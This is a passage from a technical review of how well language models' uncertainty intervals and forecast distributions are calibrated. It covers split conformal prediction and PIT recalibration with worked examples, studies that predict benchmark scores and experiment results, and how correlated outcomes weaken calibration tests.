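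Intervals centred too high or too low also cover the true value less often. Hobor and colleagues asked models what share of Americans have various health conditions or habits, and the median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Renda and colleagues drew on the same national health survey but found that models tended to overestimate, with too many true values falling in the lowest quarter of the predicted distributions. Their benchmark includes averages, such as cholesterol levels, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the type of question.

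**Reasoning effort.** The findings differ on whether more reasoning helps. Qin and Andriushchenko found that it clearly raised coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 but not for GPT-5.1. Hobor and colleagues found that intervals became wider relative to the estimates at higher effort, but coverage did not change significantly when they pooled the models. The least favourable result is from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025), which reports that GPT-5.2 was worse calibrated at its extra-high reasoning setting on KalshiBench, a set of 300 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market.

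In LifeEval, by contrast, models trained to reason were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. Their stated probabilities differed from the true ones by about 4 points on average, compared with 15 for the chat models. But the models also differ in size and training, so this doesn't show that giving one model more time to think improves its intervals. Comparisons within one model can also be misleading if it leaves many questions unanswered. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no valid answer to 89% of Hobor and colleagues' questions because it reached its text limit before answering. Its results at low and high effort therefore cover very different sets of questions.

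**Model size and generation.** Larger models usually do better than smaller ones from the same company. In Hobor and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 9.5%. Newer versions also did better in QuantSightBench. But skill at a task does not guarantee good intervals. GPT-6 Astra was the best of the models Leban and colleagues tested at judging whether the data could answer a causal question, but its intervals were its weakest point, and it ranked fourth overall on the harder of their two exams because of them.

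**Retrieval.** Search helps weaker models, such as the open-weight models in QuantSightBench, more than stronger ones. On the same questions, GPT-5.1's intervals contained the true value 76% to 78% of the time with only a short background text, depending on its reasoning effort, and 74.6% of the time when it could search. Claude Sonnet 4.5's coverage fell from 70–73% to 68.0%. Hobor and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small trial that measured errors instead of coverage. Web search raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's median error fell by about half, but that could be chance.

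### Split conformal prediction, step by step

An evaluator who has some past outcomes can widen a model's intervals by an amount calculated from those outcomes. Split conformal prediction does this with a guarantee on coverage. It is called "split" because one part of the data is used to set the correction and another part to test it.

Suppose a model has stated 90% intervals for ten benchmark scores, and the scores are now known. For each interval from L to U and outcome y, the evaluator computes

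s = max(L − y, y − U).

This is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, positive if the outcome lies outside and negative if it lies inside.

| Stated interval | Actual score | s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 62 | 58 | −4 |
| 40 to 55 | 57 | 2 |
| 71 to 80 | 78 | −2 |
| 30 to 44 | 33 | −3 |
| 62 to 70 | 55 | 7 |
| 55 to 68 | 61 | −6 |
| 80 to 90 | 89 | −1 |
| 45 to 60 | 64 | 4 |
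| 66 to 76 | 71 | −5 |
| 20 to 35 | 28 | −7 |

1. Sort the values of s: −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 2, 4, 7. Seven are negative, so the stated intervals covered 70%.
2. Compute k = 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With n = 10, this is 9.9, so k is 10.
3. Take the k-th smallest value as the correction q. Here it is the largest, 7.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by q. If the model next states 52 to 64, the corrected interval is 45 to 71.

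The corrected interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new value of s is at most q. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new s is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking, so it is at most the largest of the other ten with probability 10/11, or about 91%. This holds however the model produced its intervals and however bad they were. Methods that keep adjusting the correction as outcomes arrive, such as the quantile tracker, can work without exchangeability.

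The guarantee holds on average across possible sets of past cases as well as new ones. With ten past cases, a single miss determines the correction, and about one set in nine would give long-run coverage below 80%. With 500 cases, coverage is usually within 3 points of the target.

Epstein and colleagues used this method, with half of their 1,000 questions available for setting the correction. Coverage on the other half came close to the target for all three models, including at 99%. The interval score fell by 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals. Since this score penalises width, the drop shows that the added coverage outweighed the loss of precision.

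Hobor and colleagues scaled the correction to each interval's width, because adding the same amount to a percentage and to a salary makes no sense. They divided each error by the width of the stated interval, took the matching quantile q of these ratios, and replaced each interval with the point estimate plus or minus q times the old width. Suppose a model estimates 18% with an interval from 15% to 21%, which is 6 points wide, and q is 3. The new interval runs from 0% to 36%, six times as wide as the old one, because the correction extends q widths in each direction. Their values of q were typically between 2 and 5, so the corrected intervals were 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, not 2 to 5 times as the paper states. After the correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

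Results are less consistent when past cases are scarce. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied several conformal methods to ratings language models gave other texts. Most of the methods came close to 90% coverage on summaries, but most fell short on reasoning tasks, where the dataset was much smaller.

### Recalibrating the PIT

Conformal prediction as described corrects intervals at only one confidence level and moves both ends by the same amount. If a forecaster's misses all fall on one side, this makes the interval needlessly wide on the other. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon's method uses past PIT values to correct the whole distribution.

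Let R(p) be the share of past PIT values at or below p. If the forecasts are PIT calibrated, R(p) = p. If not, the method replaces each new forecast F by R(F(y)). When R is continuous and increasing, and describes new cases as well as past ones, the new PIT is uniform:

P(R(F(Y)) ≤ u) = P(F(Y) ≤ R⁻¹(u)) = R(R⁻¹(u)) = u.

In practice R comes from a limited sample, so Kuleshov and colleagues fit it by isotonic regression, which keeps it from decreasing.

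In the earlier example of 100 benchmark scores, 12%, 38%, 65%, 85% and 98% of the scores were at or below the model's stated 0.05-, 0.25-, 0.5-, 0.75- and 0.95-quantiles. To correct the median, the evaluator finds the level whose stated quantile had half of the past scores at or below it. Linear interpolation between 38% at level 0.25 and 65% at level 0.5 gives a level of 0.36, so the corrected median is the model's stated 0.36-quantile.

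For a forecast with quantiles of 48, 56, 62, 68 and 76, the same steps give:

| Level | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated quantile | 48 | 56 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Corrected quantile | below 48 | 52 | 58.7 | 65 | 74.2 |

The whole distribution moves down, including the upper end, which conformal prediction would have raised. But the data don't determine the corrected 0.05-quantile. Because 12% of scores fell below the lowest stated quantile, the corrected one must lie further down, where the forecast gives no quantiles and the value depends on the tail the evaluator chooses. This is a serious limitation for language models, because outcomes often fall outside even the widest range they state. Asking for more extreme quantiles would help only if the model moved them outwards, and in FermiEval, 99% intervals had hardly higher coverage than 90% intervals.

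Epstein et al. and Hobor et al. both corrected intervals at chosen levels, so their results do not show how well PIT recalibration works on a language model's full distributions.

### A correct average with wrong intervals

Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are hard. A model's forecast errors are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 5 points on easy questions and 20 on hard ones. The model states a standard deviation of 10 for every question. Its 90% intervals reach 16.4 points on either side of the forecast and cover 79.4% of outcomes overall, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage in QuantSightBench.

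With plenty of past cases, conformal prediction extends every interval to 25.6 points on either side:

| 90% interval | Coverage on easy questions | Coverage on hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated, ±16.4 | 99.9% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Corrected, ±25.6 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Right for each type, ±8.2 or ±32.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Overall coverage is now exactly right, but the intervals on easy questions have gone from twice to three times as wide as necessary, and those on hard questions still miss twice as often as they should. Dividing by the stated width, as Hobor and colleagues did, makes no difference here because every stated width is the same. Their method works well when the stated widths are all wrong by the same factor, since multiplying by one number then corrects them all. The hard-easy effect suggests that the factor often differs.

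PIT recalibration gives the same 90% interval in this example. It also makes the other levels right on average, but it cannot separate the easy questions from the hard ones, because the model's forecasts don't distinguish between them.

When coverage is already right on average, neither method changes anything. The model with two task types, which states ranges twice as wide as the true ones, has a uniform PIT and 90% coverage. Its conformal correction is zero and R(p) equals p, so both methods leave all its wrong distributions unchanged.

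The same cancellation can occur with real data. *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) reports that the 80% intervals from a statistical method for forecasting time series covered 64.7% of outcomes on road traffic and 96.2% on exchange rates. If equal numbers of cases from each were pooled, the intervals would cover about 80.5% of outcomes, and a correction fitted to the pool would barely change them. The paper concludes that no single correction can help when the errors go in both directions.

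The evaluator can fix this by correcting each group separately. In the example with easy and hard questions, conformal prediction lengthens the intervals for hard questions by 16.4 points at each end and shortens those for easy questions by 8.2 points at each end. The coverage guarantee then holds within each group, as long as the evaluator can tell which group a new question belongs to before its outcome is known.

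Each group also needs its own past cases. With n cases, even the largest value of s guarantees coverage of only n/(n + 1), so a 90% guarantee requires at least 9 cases and a 95% guarantee at least 19. Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each dataset and recommend at least 15 cases, which can guarantee at most 93.75% coverage. Their corrections can account for a model that is more accurate about jobs than about health, but easy and hard questions within one dataset still get the same correction.

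## Predicted benchmark scores and experiment results

Benchmark scores and experiment results are convenient for testing a forecaster because a laboratory can produce new ones when it needs them and can often repeat an experiment. Few studies have used this advantage to test whole predicted distributions. Most ask a language model for a single number and measure how far it is from the result.

### How close single predictions come

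EvalCast, the test set behind *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, pairs 2,290 descriptions of evaluations with their published scores. An earlier version of the paper, *Look Before You Leap* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025), called the test set Precog. GPT-5's predictions missed by 14.6 to 14.8 points on average, depending on the version and the year of the results. Always predicting the average score would have missed by 21.4 points on results from 2023 and 2024 and 23.0 on those from 2025. GPT-5 did about as well on the 2025 results, which appeared after its training data ended, so it was probably not just recalling published scores. On a smaller set of 140 scores, it missed by 13.6 points, while seven computer scientists missed by 19.6.

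The average error also indicates how wide calibrated intervals around these predictions would be. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, their average size is σ√(2/π), or 0.80σ. An average error of 14.7 points then means a standard deviation of about 18.4, and a 90% interval extends 30 points on either side of the prediction, from 32 to 92 for a predicted score of 62. Stating this uncertainty would still improve the forecasts, lowering their average CRPS from 14.7 to 18.4/√π = 10.4 points.

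*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given the earlier experiments from the same research run and their scores. It measured each error in steps, where one step is the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.608 steps, while a forecaster who knows the true average result of every experiment would have an estimated error of 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between the two.

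Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 experimental records covering nine research environments, such as the training of a particular small model. A language model predicted the median gains of 598 unseen experiments across five of these environments. Its average error fell in all five when it could read records of earlier experiments from the same environment. In one environment, which trains a model on mathematics, the error fell from 1.58 to 0.91 percentage points.

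Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small language model on logs from 497,056 programs to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including its validation score. The predicted score was within 5% of the real one for 78.1% of test programs. Copying the score of the most similar training program came that close for 55.6%. The test programs were new, but they addressed the same 17 tasks as the training programs.

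Experimental results in the natural sciences appear to be harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked about 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. A numerical answer counts as correct if it falls within a range that experts chose. The range does not come from the model, so it cannot be used to check the model's uncertainty.

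### Confidence ratings and yes-or-no forecasts

Precog also asked for a confidence level with each prediction. Among GPT-5's most confident predictions of accuracy scores, the average error fell to 9.9 points. This result shows only that errors tend to shrink as confidence rises, though Park and colleagues describe the uncertainty as well calibrated. A confidence of 70% in a predicted score of 62 can't be checked against how often such predictions are correct unless the question specifies how close to 62 the score must be. An evaluator could make the ratings testable by collecting past errors at each confidence level and using their spread as the distribution around new predictions at that level.

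MLE-World's confidence is the probability of the most likely type of program error, with "no error" as one of the types. Predicted scores also tended to be more accurate when this probability was high, but it does not give a range for the score. In SciPredict, models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they reported, while human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated outcomes more predictable.

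Yes-or-no forecasts can be checked directly. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents designed experiments and gave probabilities for events they had registered in advance. Their Brier score was 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based on how often such events occurred in other projects. On average, GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. The probability that a score passes a threshold gives one point of the distribution F.

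### Two studies that asked for ranges

In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had an agent write programs that find patterns in DNA. Before testing each program, the agent stated a range for its score. In the five versions of the set-up that asked for ranges, the ranges contained 32% to 61% of the scores. In four of those versions, most scores outside the range fell below it, so the agent usually expected better results than it got. Its calibration did not improve during a run, even though it could see how its earlier predictions had turned out. Smith does not compare these shares with a nominal level, so they don't show exactly how far the ranges fell short.

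Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to predict ranges for how well four algorithms that infer causes from data would perform on 13 datasets. They ran each algorithm 100 times on each dataset and found that only 15.9% of the models' ranges contained the average result. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share, 39.4%, compared with 36.5% for ranges drawn at random.

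Three features of this study make its figures hard to interpret:

- Only one of the three prompts named a level, 95%, and the researchers averaged the ranges from all three.
- The 95% prompt asks about typical single runs, but the check uses the average of 100 runs. The average usually lies near the centre of the single results, so correct ranges would have contained it nearly every time. The shortfall is therefore real, but 95% is not the right target.
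- Random ranges do well because many are wide. If both ends are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the range contains the value 0.5 half of the time. An interval score would penalise that width.

Venkatesh and colleagues also report that the models' ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' 95% confidence intervals. If those confidence intervals are ordinary ones for the mean of 100 runs, a correct range for single runs would also be about ten times as wide as them.

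None of these studies asked a language model for several quantiles of the same score, which a PIT histogram needs.

| Study | What the model states | What the outcomes can test |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, EvalCast | One score | Size of the errors |
| Park and colleagues, Precog | One score and a confidence level | Whether errors shrink as confidence rises |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | One score | Size of the errors, compared with noise |
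| Wang and colleagues | A median | Size of the errors, and whether half of the results fall below the median |
| Ko and colleagues | One score and the probability of each error type | Size of the errors, and calibration for error types |
| Sehwag and colleagues | An answer and ratings | Accuracy at each rating |
| Smith | A range | Share of scores inside, and side of the misses |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | A range, with a level in one prompt of three | Share of averages inside |

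### What a predicted score should be uncertain about

A distribution for a benchmark score has to allow for several sources of uncertainty:

- **Ability.** The forecaster does not know how often the AI system succeeds at this kind of task.
- **Items.** A benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have written, and another selection would give another score.
- **Training and sampling.** A newly trained model depends on its random seed, and a finished model can answer the same question differently each time.
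- **Scoring.** A human or AI grader can judge the same answer differently, and a program that extracts answers can misread them.

If the sources of uncertainty are independent, their variances add. Suppose the standard deviations are 8 points for ability, 4.6 for items and sampled answers together, 2 for training and 1 for scoring. The total standard deviation is then √(64 + 21 + 4 + 1) = 9.5 points. A forecaster who allows only for the items and sampled answers states a standard deviation of 4.6 points, less than half the total, and its 90% intervals contain about 57% of the scores.

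When a benchmark is small, standard formulas can understate even the part of the uncertainty that comes from the items. In simulations with pass-or-fail items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that 95% confidence intervals based on the t-distribution contained the true mean 72% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. A t-based interval has zero width if the system passes every item. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, contained the true mean about 95% of the time at both sizes.

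### What repeated runs reveal and leave out

To measure how much of the uncertainty is noise, Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of their experiments nine times each, with new random seeds, and scored the results again. From the spread, they estimated that a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average would still miss single results by 0.211 steps on average. If results are normally distributed, this noise floor implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 steps, so even that forecaster's 90% intervals would have to extend about 0.43 steps on either side of the true average.

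Nine runs give only a rough estimate of the noise in one experiment. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.68 to 1.92 times the measured one. Pooling the six experiments from each task narrows the interval to 0.83 to 1.25 times the pooled estimate, if all six are equally noisy.

Wang and colleagues repeated only the unchanged reference recipes, running each three times in each of five environments. In the Nanochat environment, the three runs had a standard deviation of 0.0057 bits per byte. If changed recipes vary as much, a forecaster who knew the exact median would still miss a single result by about 0.0045 on average. The optimizer prediction that missed by only 0.001 must therefore have been partly luck.

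Repeated runs don't capture variation from anything that is the same in every run. In TasteVal, an AI coder turns each written description into a program, and another coder might make different choices. Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure this variation, so they call their floor a lower bound.

Running a benchmark again with the same questions also leaves out the choice of items. Suppose a system answers half of all possible questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, so its average is 70%. On a fixed set of 100 questions, 50 of each kind, its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of

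100 × √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55)/2/100) = 3.8 points.

If each run uses a new random set of 100 questions, the number of easy questions also varies, and the standard deviation rises to 4.6 points.

Repeated runs of one case do not test a stated distribution directly either, because the distribution should also cover what the forecaster does not know. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the gain from a training change is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.010 bits per byte and a standard deviation of 0.010. The forecaster's uncertainty about the change's average gain has a standard deviation of 0.008, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.006. Together these give the stated standard deviation, √(0.008² + 0.006²) = 0.010. If the true average turns out to be 0.018, about 91% of repeated runs will exceed the stated median. The forecaster may still be perfectly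 calibrated, because for other changes the true average will be lower than expected.

Twenty runs of one change therefore give 20 PIT values but only one draw of the unknown average. Repeated runs can still expose overconfidence if the evaluator has them for many changes. A calibrated forecaster's variance includes both the noise between runs and the uncertainty about the average, so on average it cannot be smaller than the variance between runs. Nobody can separate these two parts for an event that happens only once.

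### From item probabilities to a total score

Some forecasters predict the result of each benchmark item instead of the total score. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), a predictor used a language model's estimates of whether an AI system would pass each test case. Before seeing any graded answers, the predictor had a Brier score of 0.199 on 39 cases from seven benchmarks, versus 0.250 for always predicting 50%. Adding up the item probabilities gives the expected total, but the spread of the total also depends on how correlated the item results are.

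Suppose a benchmark has n items, each with probability p of a correct answer, and every pair of items has correlation ρ. The number of correct answers has variance

n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 benchmark items correctly, and the results are uncorrelated, the variance of its score is 21 and the standard deviation is 4.6 points. If the correlation between items is only 0.05, the variance is 21 × 5.95 = 125 and the standard deviation is 11.2 points. A forecaster who assumes independence states a 90% interval from about 62 to 78. With a correlation of 0.05, that interval contains the score only about half the time.

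Uncertainty about the system's ability is enough to create this correlation. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the overall success rate has a standard deviation of 10.2 points around 70%, the results on any two items have a correlation of 0.05, because a higher success rate makes success on every item more likely. Adding items doesn't remove this uncertainty. With 1,000 items, the standard deviation of the score is 1.4 points under independence but 10.3 with the correlation, and the 90% interval that assumes independence contains the score only 18% of the time.

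To detect the problem, the evaluator has to compare predicted totals with actual totals. Checking the item probabilities would not reveal it, because over many systems, 70% of the items with a stated probability of 70% succeed in both cases. A forecaster can produce a suitable distribution by drawing a success rate from its beliefs about the system's ability and then drawing item outcomes at that rate, or it can state quantiles of the total directly.

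Item probabilities can also be wrong on average, which makes the predicted total too high or too low. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success on 77% of their tasks but succeeded on 22%. On 100 tasks, the predicted total would be 55 successes too high, or 13 standard deviations if the tasks were independent.

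### A design for testing predicted score distributions

Suppose an evaluator wants to check whether a model's predicted score distributions are calibrated on four kinds of benchmark: knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. To detect 90% intervals that contain only 80% of the scores, the evaluator needs about 118 independent cases per group, assuming 80% power and a Bonferroni correction for four tests. With one score per benchmark, that means about 480 benchmarks in total. Precog drew on 1,019 papers that introduced datasets, so a test of this size is feasible. Several scores from one benchmark would add less information than scores from new benchmarks, and even errors on different benchmarks can be correlated.

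Each question should be about the score of a single run and specify the AI system and its version, the settings, the number of items, the metric and the scoring program. The forecasting model gives the 0.05-, 0.25-, 0.5-, 0.75- and 0.95-quantiles for that score and must not be able to look it up. When Park and colleagues tried GPT-5's built-in web search, about 70% of the papers containing the answers became identifiable, so they built a search tool that excluded such papers.

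The evaluator picks 24 benchmarks at random and runs each nine times in total, which adds 192 runs to the original 480. Only the first run of each benchmark counts as the outcome in the calibration tests. Using the average of nine runs instead would make a calibrated model look underconfident, because averages vary less than single results. Where a larger pool of questions exists, the evaluator can also draw new sets from it to measure how much scores vary with the choice of questions.

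Before seeing any scores, the evaluator publishes the four groups and a second division by whether the stated median is below or above 50. There is a precedent in statistical forecasts of benchmark scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) predicts quantiles of scores from the computing power used in training and reports the coverage error separately for each range of computing power.

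A laboratory that will use the forecasts to choose experiments also needs enough selected cases to test separately. Wang and colleagues chose three candidates from each set of 16, and at that rate 480 candidates would yield 90 selected cases. Selecting the highest predicted results favours cases where the model was too optimistic, and so does training an agent against predicted results.

The evaluator compares the model's weighted interval score with that of a forecaster who always states the distribution of past scores on the same metric. Where other systems' scores exist, a statistical method is a harder baseline. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used two public leaderboards to build 95% prediction intervals that contained nearly all the observed scores. The intervals in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) narrowed as the number of scores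 the method used from the same benchmark rose from 5 to 20. A language model that reads only a description has none of these scores, so the comparison also measures how much those scores help.

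## When the outcomes are not independent

Most calibration tests check both that each PIT value is uniformly distributed and that the PIT values are independent, but calibration implies only uniformity. Related errors can therefore make a perfect forecaster fail a test of uniformity or a poor forecaster pass one.

### When an ideal forecaster's PIT values are independent

Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, give the exact condition. If each forecast on its own is auto-calibrated, the PIT values are uniform but may be dependent. They are also independent if each forecast is the right distribution given all earlier forecasts and outcomes:

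P(Yᵢ ≤ y | F₁, Y₁, …, Fᵢ₋₁, Yᵢ₋₁, Fᵢ) = Fᵢ(y) for every i and y.

Under this condition, the PIT of case i is uniform whatever happened before, so it is independent of all earlier PIT values.

A forecaster can break this condition by ignoring outcomes it could have used. Suppose that in the weather simulation the state of the atmosphere, μ, stays the same for ten days at a time. The climatological forecaster, who always states the long-run distribution, is still auto-calibrated each day, but its PIT values for days that share the same μ have a correlation of 0.48. An ideal forecaster who sees μ has independent PIT values.

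Correct forecasts can have dependent errors if each is issued before the earlier outcomes are known. Suppose the silver price follows a random walk, and each week a forecaster states the right distribution for the price four weeks later. Each error is the sum of four weekly changes, and forecasts issued one week apart share three of them, so their errors have a correlation of 0.75. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) allows for this dependence in its definition of calibration for forecasts made h steps ahead. Each PIT must be uniform given the PIT values already known when the forecaster issued the forecast. The definition leaves open how the PIT values of forecasts issued less than h steps apart are related.

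Independent, uniform PIT values don't prove that the stated distributions are right, either. The unfocused forecaster never states the right distribution, but Arnold and colleagues give a version of this forecaster whose PIT values are independent and uniform.

### Many forecasts of one outcome

A model might update its forecast of the 2027 silver deficit every month. Twelve monthly forecasts produce twelve PIT values, but all of them depend on the same outcome.

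Wilkinson and Ferro's main result is a test for such sequences that compares each forecast with the next one instead of with the outcome. Suppose the January forecast is normal with mean 20 and standard deviation 25 million ounces, and the February forecast has mean 32 and standard deviation 20. The evaluator draws a random value from the February distribution, say 40, and finds its PIT under the January forecast. Since 40 is 0.8 standard deviations above 20, this "synthetic" PIT is 0.79. For the last forecast, the evaluator computes an ordinary PIT from the real outcome. If every forecast is right given all the earlier ones, the twelve values are independent and uniform.

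A calibrated forecaster cannot revise its forecast in a predictable direction, so the February distribution must equal the January one on average. In the example, the January variance of 625 must equal the average February variance plus the variance of the change in the mean. If the February standard deviation is always 20, the mean has to move by about 15 million ounces in a typical month, because 625 − 400 = 15².

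In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, a forecaster moves only halfway towards each new best estimate to avoid changing too much at once, so its synthetic PIT values depend on its earlier forecasts. Another forecaster updates its mean correctly but believes that each new piece of information varies twice as much as it does. An older test would miss this error because it looks only at changes in the mean, but the error makes the synthetic PIT values fall near 0.5 too often.

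The test mainly checks whether a forecaster updates coherently. Of the twelve values from the monthly forecasts, only the last compares a forecast with the actual silver deficit, and the other eleven check the forecasts for consistency. Replacing the deficit with an unrelated number would change only that last value, so the test would probably still pass.

### One new model, many benchmarks

AI models that score high on one test tend to score high on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 language models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

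These are correlations between scores, but calibration tests depend on correlations between forecast errors. A forecaster can allow for most of what a system's scores have in common if it already knows how capable the system is, but not if the system is new and untested. In the earlier breakdown of a predicted score's uncertainty, not knowing the system's ability accounted for 64 of the total variance of 90. If the forecaster misjudges ability by the same amount on every benchmark, the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 64/90 = 0.71. If the errors are also normal, misses of the 90% intervals have a correlation of about 0.34.

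Questions about world events share causes too. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that the 2024 US presidential election affected the answers to many political and economic questions about 2025, and the COVID-19 pandemic affected nearly every question of practical interest. A forecaster can exploit this by treating one election result as certain and basing all its other forecasts on it, which makes it look excellent if the guess is right. When evaluators compare many models, the top one is therefore likely to be overconfident and lucky.

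Dependence can also make results look too regular. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance will always look perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 events happens. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the others about 0.5% each. The frequency among the five will be 20% if one of them wins and zero otherwise, so it can't match the stated 10%.

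### What dependence costs

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 predictions, 20 benchmark scores for each of 10 new AI systems. The forecaster is ideal, so its 90% intervals each have a 10% chance of missing, but misses on the same system have a correlation of 0.3. For n predictions in groups of size m, with correlation ρ inside each group and none between groups, the variance of the observed coverage is

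0.9 × 0.1/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The last factor is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Kish. Here it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 200 predictions carry as much information about coverage as 200/6.7 ≈ 30 independent ones, and the standard error grows from 2.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

An exact binomial test that assumes independence rejects if there are 11 or fewer misses, or 30 or more. The expected number of misses is 20, but the standard deviation is 11.0 instead of the 4.2 that independence would give. The ideal forecaster therefore fails about 40% of the time, although the test is meant to reject it at most 5% of the time. A test corrected for the dependence rejects a model for overconfidence only when observed coverage is below about 79%, so it would fail to reject a model with a true coverage of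 80% slightly more than half the time.

More benchmarks per system hardly help:

| Predictions | Arrangement | Effective number | Standard error of 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 systems, 1 score each | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 40 systems, 5 scores each | 91 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 10 systems, 20 scores each | 30 | 5.5 points |
| 2,000 | 10 systems, 200 scores each | 33 | 5.2 points |
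| 200 | 1 system, 200 scores | 3.3 | 16.5 points |

The effective number of scores stays below the number of systems divided by ρ, however many scores the evaluator adds. The evaluator should therefore spread the 480 benchmarks in the design for testing predicted score distributions over many AI systems. If all 480 scores came from one system, they would count as about three independent scores.

The loss of information also depends on what the evaluator measures. When errors on two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.71, the indicators of whether each score falls below its stated median have a correlation of 0.50. For checking medians, the 200 predictions carry only as much information as about 19 independent ones. An ideal forecaster who has slightly misjudged a few systems can easily produce a sloping PIT histogram.

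Some of the results for language models still hold after this correction. The best model in QuantSightBench fell 10.9 points short of its 90% target, and a design effect of 6.7 would widen the margin for chance from about 2.5 points to only 6.5.

### Testing with whole groups

The usual remedy is to treat the group as the unit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Let d be a group's number of misses minus the number expected from the overall miss rate. With groups of equal size, the standard error of coverage is

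√(sum of d² over all groups)/n.

Suppose the ten systems have 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 9, 0, 3 and 5 misses, 20 in all. The average is 2, the squared differences add up to 80, and the standard error is √80/200, or 4.5 percentage points. The formula treats a group as one observation if all its results are the same, and gives close to the ordinary standard error if the results within groups are unrelated.

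An evaluator can get a similar answer by resampling, which also works for measures without a simple formula, such as the largest gap in a hit-rate curve. The evaluator draws ten systems at random with replacement, keeps all 20 scores for each, computes the measure, and repeats this thousands of times. The software library *evalci* (2026) has a function for this. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) resampled whole events 10,000 times to test a forecasting method. Its final test had 1,173 questions about 947 events, fewer than the estimated 1,800 or so events it needed, and did not confirm the method's improvement.

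The effect of grouping varies. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals by language models, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling groups instead of single comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the ranking of the models.

With few groups, clustered standard errors tend to be too small. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups and says that with 11 to 20, which is still more than ten systems provide, tests meant to reject 5% of the time reject 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) proposes a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, varying around an overall rate. Such a model can work with less data, but with ten groups its results depend partly on the distribution assumed for the group rates. Neither method helps if one shock affects every group. Paleka and colleagues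 therefore recommend several separate test periods, each with a different forecast date.

Before seeing the outcomes, an evaluator can instead pick one case at random from each group, such as one score per system, and apply the ordinary tests to those cases. This is valid with any number of groups, provided the groups are independent, but it discards the rest of the data. With ten scores, the exact test rejects 90% intervals only if four or more miss, which happens only 12% of the time when true coverage is 80%.

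When forecasts follow one another in time, the evaluator can estimate the serial correlation between neighbouring results and include it in the test's variance. Knüppel and colleagues do this for tests of PIT uniformity and for their comparison of realised with expected scores. In the silver price example, 52 weekly forecasts made four weeks ahead carry as much information about the median as roughly 17 independent forecasts. The method relies on dependence fading with time, so it does not suit twenty benchmark scores of one system, which have no time order. The twentieth score is as closely related to the first as to the nineteenth.

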